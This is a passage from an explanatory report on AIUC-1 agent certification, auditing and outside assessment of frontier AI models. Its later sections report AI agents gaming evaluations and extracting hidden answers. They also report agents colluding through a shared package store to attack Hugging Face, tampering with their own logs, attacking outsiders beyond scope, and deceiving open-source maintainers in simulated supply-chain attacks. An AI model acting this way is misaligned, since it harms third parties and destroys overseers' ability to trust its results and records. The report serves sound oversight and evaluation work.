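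| Gap assessment | AIUC or the auditor (accounts differ) | A list of missing controls and documents |
| Remediation | The vendor, perhaps with AIUC's help | New or repaired controls |
| Technical evaluation | AIUC | Test results, then further repairs |
| Evidence review | The auditor | An audit report |
| Decision | AIUC | A certificate valid for 12 months |
| Retests | AIUC, at least every three months | Newer test results |
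| Renewal | The auditor and AIUC, after a year | A new certificate |

Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes scoping from the auditor's side, as the stage where auditor and client choose which agent to assess, review how the system works, and agree on the evidence the client must supply. A vendor with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), a guide by a manager at Schellman. The refund agent would therefore be assessed before one that only suggests help articles.

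In Sigman's account, AIUC's own team then helps the vendor close any gaps in its policies and safeguards. AIUC tests the agent afterwards and issues the certificate, so it may be judging safeguards it helped design. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids this for management systems. A certification body may not offer consultancy on the systems it certifies, and its auditors may describe a problem but not propose the solution.

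It is unclear whether AIUC still gives this help. The Cloud Security Alliance republished Sigman's guide in June 2026. In its July submission to the FSB, AIUC described its role as testing agents, reviewing the assessment materials and issuing certificates, and did not mention closing gaps. Sensiba wrote, while it was a provisionally accredited auditor, that the auditor works with the client to identify gaps. Neither account rules out continued help from AIUC, so a retailer should ask who wrote the vendor's policies and designed its safeguards.

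The same question applies to the auditor. When Schellman joined the scheme, it listed "certification guidance" among its tasks, alongside collecting and reporting on evidence (Schellman, 2026). Such guidance is harmless if it means telling a client which document is missing, but an auditor that drafts the document and then assesses it has a problem much like AIUC's.

Before the final audit, the vendor also repairs weaknesses that AIUC finds in testing, so few vendors are likely to fail outright, and one that struggles will probably take longer instead. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a certified seller of customer-service agents, notes that AIUC has also given a longer estimate of five to ten weeks for the whole process.

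Descriptions of the auditor's work differ in breadth. Sensiba (2026) says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls BSI's part an "Operational Controls Audit" and lists governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The two firms may be describing the same work. But the check that stops a forged receipt from producing a $900 refund should be in code, so the retailer needs to know that the auditor reviewed the code.

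The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which makes the certification decision. In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, the accountant's opinion is final, and an ISO certifier gives the decision to someone who took no part in the audit. AIUC's scheme separates the auditor from the decision-maker, but AIUC also ran the tests it is evaluating. Sensiba says it includes the technical evidence in its audit package and evaluates the whole package against AIUC-1. This gives an outsider some view of the tests, although many auditors lack the skills to spot a badly designed one.

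According to Fin, a successful vendor receives the certificate, a badge for its website, and an audit report with "third-party attestation" and the test results. In SOC 2, "attestation" refers to an accountant's opinion. An AIUC-1 report does not necessarily contain one, because BSI is a certification body, not an accounting firm.

AIUC must retest the agent at least every three months for the certificate to stay valid, but the audit of controls happens only once a year. If AIUC issued the certificate on 1 February, a retailer reading the audit report in mid-December would have evidence on controls more than ten months old, though the latest test results should be no more than three months old. Neither Fin nor Schellman states what retest result would make a vendor lose its certificate, so the retailer should ask AIUC.

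### How auditors qualify

Schellman became the first authorized auditor in February 2026. Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation that summer and listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other members of AIUC's auditor programme. BSI now also offers AIUC-1 audits.

Provisional status meant that a witness audit was already under way and that Sensiba would receive full accreditation if it completed the audit to AIUC's standards. AIUC watched Sensiba audit the customer-service platform Cresta, and Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Sensiba had advertised AIUC-1 audits while provisionally accredited, so a buyer should check the auditor's status on the date of the audit report.

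A witness audit is a good test of an auditor because the observer can see whether the team accepts weak evidence or asks for more. But one audit is a small sample, and this one may have been fairly easy. Sensiba called Cresta "an ideal client" that takes the security of its agents very seriously. AIUC would have learned less about how Sensiba handles a vendor that hides problems or cannot find its records.

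Established accreditation bodies also use witness assessments and do more of them as a certifier's work grows. For example, UAF's rules for organizations that certify people require more witness assessments as the number of examiners and certificates rises. Over each four-year cycle, UAF's reassessments must also cover every type of work it has accredited. Sensiba's announcements mention one witnessed audit, and buyers could reasonably ask how often AIUC will observe the firm again.

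Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 works differently because the accreditation body assesses the certifier and does not write the standard, test the client's AI or issue the certificate. India's accreditation body, NABCB, checks a certifier's paperwork with a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in its part of a checklist, which includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's assessors complete the rest, and the form has room for two rounds of responses.

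More than one body can also accredit a certifier. ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA all accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, so one may notice a weakness that another misses. These bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements. For AIUC-1, BSI and Sensiba both answer only to AIUC. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* concludes that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

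AIUC's approach has advantages. The company knows what its requirements mean and can correct an auditor who misreads them. It can also move quickly. Sensiba went from provisional to full AIUC-1 accreditation in a few months. By contrast, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, nine months after ISO published the standard, and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. But an auditor who finds fault with AIUC's tests has to raise it with AIUC, which controls the auditor's accreditation, and no higher body can settle the dispute.

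### What the certificate covers

An AIUC-1 certificate usually covers particular products, not the whole company. KPMG's certificate, for instance, covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's own professionals by voice to collect their expertise. The certificate is not evidence about any other agent KPMG uses or sells. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

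AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", although AIUC proposed a definition for the FSB's glossary in July 2026. AIUC's scoping method considers what the agent can do, which should make it harder for a vendor whose agent makes tool calls to avoid the requirements on them. But the vendor still decides which agent to put forward.

Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* warns that a vendor could certify a general-purpose chatbot and leave the agent that does the customer's work untested. A retailer can guard against this by asking for the agent's operating envelope, meaning the tasks, data, tools, permissions and limits within which someone has assessed and approved it. For the refund agent, a useful description might be:

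- **Agent:** Refund Agent 4.2, in the configuration that customers use.
- **Model:** the supplier's name for the model and a fixed version number.
- **Tools:** order lookup, and refunds to the original card.
- **Data:** the current customer's orders, typed messages and uploaded receipts.
- **Limits:** $200 per refund and $5,000 a day, with a clerk's approval for anything larger.
- **Users:** retail customers in the United States, writing in English.

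If the report said only "the vendor's support agent", the vendor could connect that agent to almost anything without contradicting the report. The fixed model version also matters, because some suppliers also let a vendor use a name that always points to the newest version. The model behind the refund agent could then change without any action by the vendor.

The retailer can also take the agent outside its envelope, for example by raising the refund cap to $1,000 for the holiday season or connecting a database of loyalty points. The vendor's certificate is still accurate about the product AIUC tested, but the retailer is now running something different. AIUC advised the FSB that a supplier's certificate does not show that a financial firm has properly configured and controlled its own use of the product. The same is true of a retailer, which should at least repeat the tests for anything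 it has changed.

### A new model and a new payment tool

Changes by the vendor are harder for the retailer to notice. Suppose AIUC retests the refund agent on 1 April and finds no serious failures. On 8 April, the vendor switches to a cheaper model from another supplier and adds a tool that pays refunds by bank transfer when a customer's card has expired. The next retest is due on 1 July. By then, at 2,000 conversations a day, the agent will have handled 168,000 in a version AIUC has not tested.

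The April results are weak evidence of how the new model will behave. It may resist forged receipts better than the old one, or obey them more readily. The bank-transfer tool also weakens a safeguard. Until now, the software refunded money only to the card used for the order, so a thief who broke into another customer's account could not easily collect a refund. A bank transfer could go to the thief's own account. Because the new model will decide when to request a transfer, the tester has to test the two changes together as well as separately.

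In its FSB submission, AIUC defined a material change as one reasonably capable of altering the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. Both changes meet this definition, and AIUC's list of triggers includes a new model or supplier and new tools. The bank-transfer tool probably meets two other triggers, because it newly allows the agent to move money and will require customers to supply bank details. The tool also takes the agent outside its operating envelope. AIUC advised financial institutions to revisit their deployment decision and the assurance conclusion before expanding use in this way.

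AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to repeating the whole assessment after every change, if the institution can show which parts of the system the change leaves alone. This is fairly easy for the payment tool. The tester can attack the transfers, while the auditor checks the caps, the logs and the storage of bank details. A new model could affect every answer and tool call, so AIUC would need to repeat most of its behavioural tests. Much of the auditor's evidence would still be valid, such as the reviews of staff access and the data breach response plan.

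This was advice on how financial institutions should govern AI, and it does not bind vendors that hold AIUC-1 certificates. The closest rule in AIUC-1 is E004, under which the vendor defines the changes that need formal approval and names an approver for each. The table compares AIUC's ten groups of triggers with the changes that E004 lists, and gives another relevant requirement for each group.

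| Change in AIUC's advice | Listed in E004? | Another relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model supplier | Yes | E006: vet model suppliers |
| Instructions and guardrails | Yes, for material rewrites and for adding or removing guardrails | B007: restrict who can change the system's behaviour |
| Data sources | No | A003: limit the data the agent can read |
| Tools and connected systems | No | D003: restrict, cap and log tool calls |
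| Permissions and transaction authority | No | B007: review access quarterly |
| Memory, autonomy and delegation | No | B006: limit the agent to authorized actions |
| Monitoring and human oversight | No | E015: keep activity logs |
| Hosting and critical suppliers | No | E011: record where processing happens |
| Scale, customers and intended use | Only changes to the users' workflow | C001: fit the risk taxonomy to the deployment |
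| Threats, incidents and performance | Only shifts in performance | C001: update the taxonomy after threats or incidents |

The model swap is clearly on E004's list, so the vendor has to record an approval and also vet the new supplier under E006. For any change that needs formal approval, C002 also requires internal testing and a risk assessment before release. A careful vendor could well find in this testing that the cheaper model acts on forged receipts.

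It is less clear whether the bank-transfer tool needs formal approval. The vendor might treat it as a change to the users' workflow, because customers will now enter bank details. It might also use E004's catch-all, but the July 2026 text is evidently missing a noun. It covers "other changes that drive material" and gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example. If the vendor decides that the tool needs no formal approval, C002 does not require a test before release either. D003 still applies, so the vendor should cap and log the transfers.

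The 10% example is a poor guide to either change. The vendor's existing tests contain no bank transfers, so adding the bank-transfer tool might not change the score. If the model change raised wrongful refunds from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the pass rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%, far less than 10%, but the retailer would go from about two wrongful refunds a day to four. A vendor would do better to set a separate threshold for each serious kind of failure.

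The vendor carries out all of these checks itself. The auditor can look for the approval and test records at the annual renewal, and AIUC can test the new version at the next retest if the vendor provides it. Nothing in the July release requires the vendor to tell AIUC about a change or to bring the next outside test forward. AIUC has separate guidance on scoping, certificates and re-certification, and the retailer should ask whether it adds such a duty. Unless it does, AIUC-1 requires approval and internal testing for the model swap and perhaps for the payment tool, but it requires outside testing of either change only on the normal quarterly schedule.

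### The AICPA's joint certification

The AICPA's joint certification with AIUC, still in its pilot phase, would give accountants a larger role in this process. If it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, as The Professions Cloud says, the rules of the two schemes suggest that an accountant would examine the vendor's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, an auditor accredited by AIUC would examine the controls specific to agents, and AIUC would test the agent's behaviour. A firm such as Sensiba, which does both SOC 2 and AIUC-1 work, could do both audits.

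Only a licensed accountant can sign a SOC 2 opinion, and only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate. The simplest version would therefore give the retailer one package containing a restricted SOC 2 report with the accountant's opinion and an AIUC-1 certificate with its audit report. BSI could carry out an AIUC-1 audit but would need an accounting firm for the SOC 2 part.

A single opinion that also covered AIUC's test results would be more valuable, because the accountant would need enough evidence that the tests were sound and would be accountable under professional standards for that judgment. If the opinion leaves the tests out, the retailer will be in the same position as a reader of LRQA's report on Krew, which gave assurance over the company's governance but not over the figures from Coval's tests. The retailer should be able to tell from the opinion page whether the tests are covered.

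The retailer should also compare the scopes and dates of the two parts. A SOC 2 Type II report covers a past period, while an AIUC-1 certificate runs for the following year. A vendor that launched its refund agent in September could have a SOC 2 report for the year to June and a new AIUC-1 certificate. Both would be genuine, but the accountant would have examined the company's controls as they operated before the agent launched.

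### What to ask the vendor for

The Cloud Security Alliance now includes AIUC-1 certifications in its STAR registry, and the retailer can start there to confirm that a vendor's certificate exists. For anything more, it needs documents from the vendor, probably under a confidentiality agreement:

1. **The full audit report.** Fin also advises buyers to ask for the report and not just the badge. If the vendor refuses, the retailer should treat the certificate as weak evidence.
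2. **The operating envelope.** It should match the product on offer, including the model version and every tool.
3. **The version of AIUC-1 and the optional controls selected.** The retailer should look for human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) and a way to stop the agent (C009).
4. **The auditor's status and role.** The report should identify the auditor. The vendor should add who helped to close the gaps.
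5. **Results from the first round of tests and the latest retest.** Both should have dates. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also suggests asking what testing supports the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.
6. **Open findings and conditions.** AIUC advised the FSB that an assurance record should include both, as well as the events that call for reassessment.
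7. **A list of changes since the last retest.** For each one, the vendor should have the approval and test records that E004 and C002 call for.

A vendor that follows E004 will already have the list of changes. One that takes three weeks to compile it probably does not track changes well, and the retailer would be relying on that tracking for the rest of the contract.

The contract can also address what the certificate does not cover. The retailer could require 14 days' notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a tool that moves money, with an exception for urgent security fixes. It could also reserve the right to keep a new payment tool switched off until an outsider has tested it. In the example, the vendor would have had to announce the bank-transfer tool by 25 March, a week before the April retest, and AIUC could have tested the tool during that retest.

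## How outside assessors examine frontier models and their developers

An AIUC-1 certificate gives the retailer some evidence about the refund agent, but hardly any about the model underneath it. People testing the agent's handling of refunds have no reason to check whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so the certificate relies on the developer's own claims about those risks.

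OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains claims of this kind. A system card is a developer's description of a new model, its tests and its safeguards. OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research. Even a long record of correct payments by the refund agent would not be evidence for or against that classification.

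The agent is also only one use of the model. Developers use their models internally too, often long before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. A certificate for a customer's product can't cover this internal use. A separate group of assessors, chiefly METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the government institutes, deals directly with the developers to examine it.

### From contract to system card

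An outside assessment starts with a contract. METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

The developer and the assessor also have to agree on what the assessor will see. METR could send text to the model and get answers through a programming interface, as a paying customer can. It also had access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed and to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model produces before it answers. OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company.

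Removing the safeguards changes what a test measures. Developers often run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing with the classifiers off shows what the model might do for an attacker who got past them, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the product. Readers of an assessment therefore need to know which version the assessor used.

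Too little time can limit an assessment's findings as much as too little access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI built a simulated company network and asked OpenAI's models to take control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. An assessor who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. UK AISI has also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, so a hurried assessment will probably make a model look less capable than it is.

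Assessors usually use their own tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three suites, including one in which the model attacks current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model Irregular compared solved any at the top level, "Elite".

The developer then reviews the draft. METR considers this reasonable because it prevents accidental leaks of trade secrets. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

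Finally, the developer may summarize the findings in its system card, which few customers read. Socket, a software-security vendor, says in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI put unfavourable outside findings about GPT-6 Astra in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. If the assessor has published its own report, a buyer should read that too.

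### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of assessment. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could all gain work from such audits.

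Researchers have found that most outside assessments today rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Outsiders often can't tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give private access usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR's agreement with OpenAI is an example.

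Brundage and colleagues also object to judging a company only by testing its model, because a test of the model's answers would not reveal whether someone could steal it or whether managers might ignore a warning. They want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI, as well as how the whole company handles these risks.

Because audits differ so much in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence each audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader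 view of its risks. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, the auditor would take fewer assumptions on trust, and at AAL-4, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy and question the safety team. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the dates of the tests with records of internal use. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not altered those records or left a second system out of them. Few outsiders could confirm everything a developer runs on its own computers in the way that a bank can confirm a company's balance for a financial auditor.

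Each step up would presumably take longer, because the auditor has more evidence to gather and check. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions, even from a long audit, may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing subjects, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest. Under their proposal, a finding would lapse once one of its key assumptions no longer held, a rule that the July release of AIUC-1 does not include.

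### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

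Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if the tester discards them. The time horizon would therefore be below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more than this:

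| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. UK AISI also reported, in July 2026, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

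By publishing all three figures, METR showed readers that the test no longer worked properly for this model. OpenAI could have published any one of them and accurately called it a time horizon. A developer with a model to sell has little reason to draw attention to this useful finding.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model was below "High", a lower threshold. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

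The assessment fits best at AAL-1. METR had more access than an ordinary customer, including to the version without safeguards and the raw reasoning. But it mostly tested one model's capabilities, relied on OpenAI's scores and questionnaire answers for important points, and did not examine the company as a whole. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

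### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. After the break-in, METR got closer access to OpenAI's internal records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices.

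OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they collaborated and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation would cover. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help.

The investigators had planned to stay for two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their draft reports that this set had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196. To check whether the broader set covered the incident, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents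 in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded from their messages and reasoning that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

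The investigators also found that some agents had tampered with the record of their own actions and could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such false entries, although all the cases METR found were small experiments. This qualifies the advice that auditors should trust records of tool calls over stated reasoning. The refund agent's vendor should keep the agent's log where the agent can't alter it, and the auditor should test that separation.

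METR's evidence had weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attacking agents also used. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had misled them. Nearly all the other attackers used an internal research model, which the investigators could not query because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

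OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that no important redaction went unexplained. It also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims. But METR, as an outsider, read the raw records, so the public does not have to rely only on OpenAI for the number of attackers, their apparent motive or the tampering. The cause is less certain. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes dealt with the cause, which could take weeks or months.

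### When outside testers lose control

The Hugging Face attack grew out of OpenAI's own testing, but outside testers have had similar failures. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but its monitoring had evidently missed the early signs, because some of the activity had been sustained.

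According to OpenAI's account of the test, UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the classifiers on OpenAI's model. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. UK AISI intended to authorize attacks only inside the simulation. A prompt like this can leave a gap, because most of the internet may be on neither list.

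Judging by its response, the institute seems to accept much of the responsibility. According to SecurityBrief UK, it is tightening internet access in its cyber tests and adding real-time monitoring that can stop an agent. It is also reviewing its test designs so that containment does not depend on the model staying within its limits. That last change seems the most important, since these tests are meant to find out what a model does under pressure.

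Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration that had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. If that is right, either party could have prevented the breaches by checking the connection before the first run. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* says that a private cybersecurity tester also reported that models had exploited parts of the open internet.

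Contracts for this work should therefore specify who checks that the test environment is sealed, who monitors the runs and who notifies any victims. UK AISI worked with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the affected users.

UK AISI then used simulations to investigate why its incident happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions in simulated hacking challenges, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. When models stopped short of a full attack, some cited harm or scope as the reason. Others cited practical obstacles, which is less reassuring because a more capable model might overcome them.

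Setup errors can also distort a result without hurting anyone. When UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, a misconfigured router let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, Help Net Security reported in December. UK AISI disclosed both the error and the lack of human defenders on the network, so readers can allow for them.

### UK AISI's simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

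UK AISI drew on these incidents to design a test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model would attack outsiders to finish a task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses.

The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Each scenario set a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most began with a summary of those attempts. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, so the tested model could not reach a real network. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

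In a typical full attack, GPT-6 Astra found that part of the target's system matched an open-source project and looked up its maintainer. It wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code, often with a misleading explanation. It tried to deliver the code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios.

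OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket also cites OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

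Both sets of results could be accurate, because small differences in a test can greatly change its results. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behaviour and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's tests may have drawn the boundaries more clearly, or may have included fewer situations likely to lead to such attacks. UK AISI found conditions under which OpenAI's general claim failed.

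In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A retailer that relies on human approval for large refunds should require a clerk's recorded decision, not a routine message, to release the money.

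The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out attacks, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. But some runs ended before the model had finished an attack, so longer runs might have raised the figure. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which the researchers consider the main limitation of their results.

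### Embedded evaluators

Pre-release testing covers only the models that a developer plans to release. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so no pre-release assessment would have included it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outside evaluators need the same level of access as employees. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. The argument holds even though Apollo has been preparing to become such an evaluator and would benefit from the change.

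In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to host them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice drew attention because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

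In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). According to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

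METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are much better for readers than those of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, in which OpenAI could have blocked whole conclusions.

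METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Evaluated by an outside organization" could therefore describe very different work, depending on the tier.

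OpenAI took longer and has so far promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will treat this phase as a step towards full access.

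Employee-level access could bring an assessment up to AAL-2, because evaluators can compare the company's statements with its records and question the people who made those statements. The evaluators still have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they start from the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or disprove each one and report the result publicly. If OpenAI claimed that its monitoring covered every internal use of its models, for example, an evaluator could look for a use that the monitoring had missed. One missed use would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require a complete list of internal uses, which the evaluator would have to get from OpenAI.

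## Who pays the auditor, and what is known about audits bought by the audited

The firm that audits the refund agent's vendor depends on the vendor for its income, much as an embedded evaluator depends on the developer for access. The vendor chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides a year later whether to hire the same firm again. AIUC-1 has no list price, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI security testing. The cost varies with the size of the deployment, the auditor and the repairs the agent needs. The retailer relies on the result but has no part in these decisions. Unless it asks for the full report, it sees only a badge, which is the same whether the vendor paid for a thorough audit or a quick one.

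Being paid by the vendor can affect even an honest auditor's judgment. Suppose the auditor samples 25 changes to the agent's instructions and finds two without an approval. It could report a failed control, or accept the vendor's explanation that an engineer was ill that week. It could ask to see the code that enforces the refund cap, or settle for a screenshot. An experienced auditor could defend either choice. But the stricter choice takes more hours and might lose the auditor the client. Leniency hurts the auditor only if the agent fails badly and someone traces the failure back to the audit.

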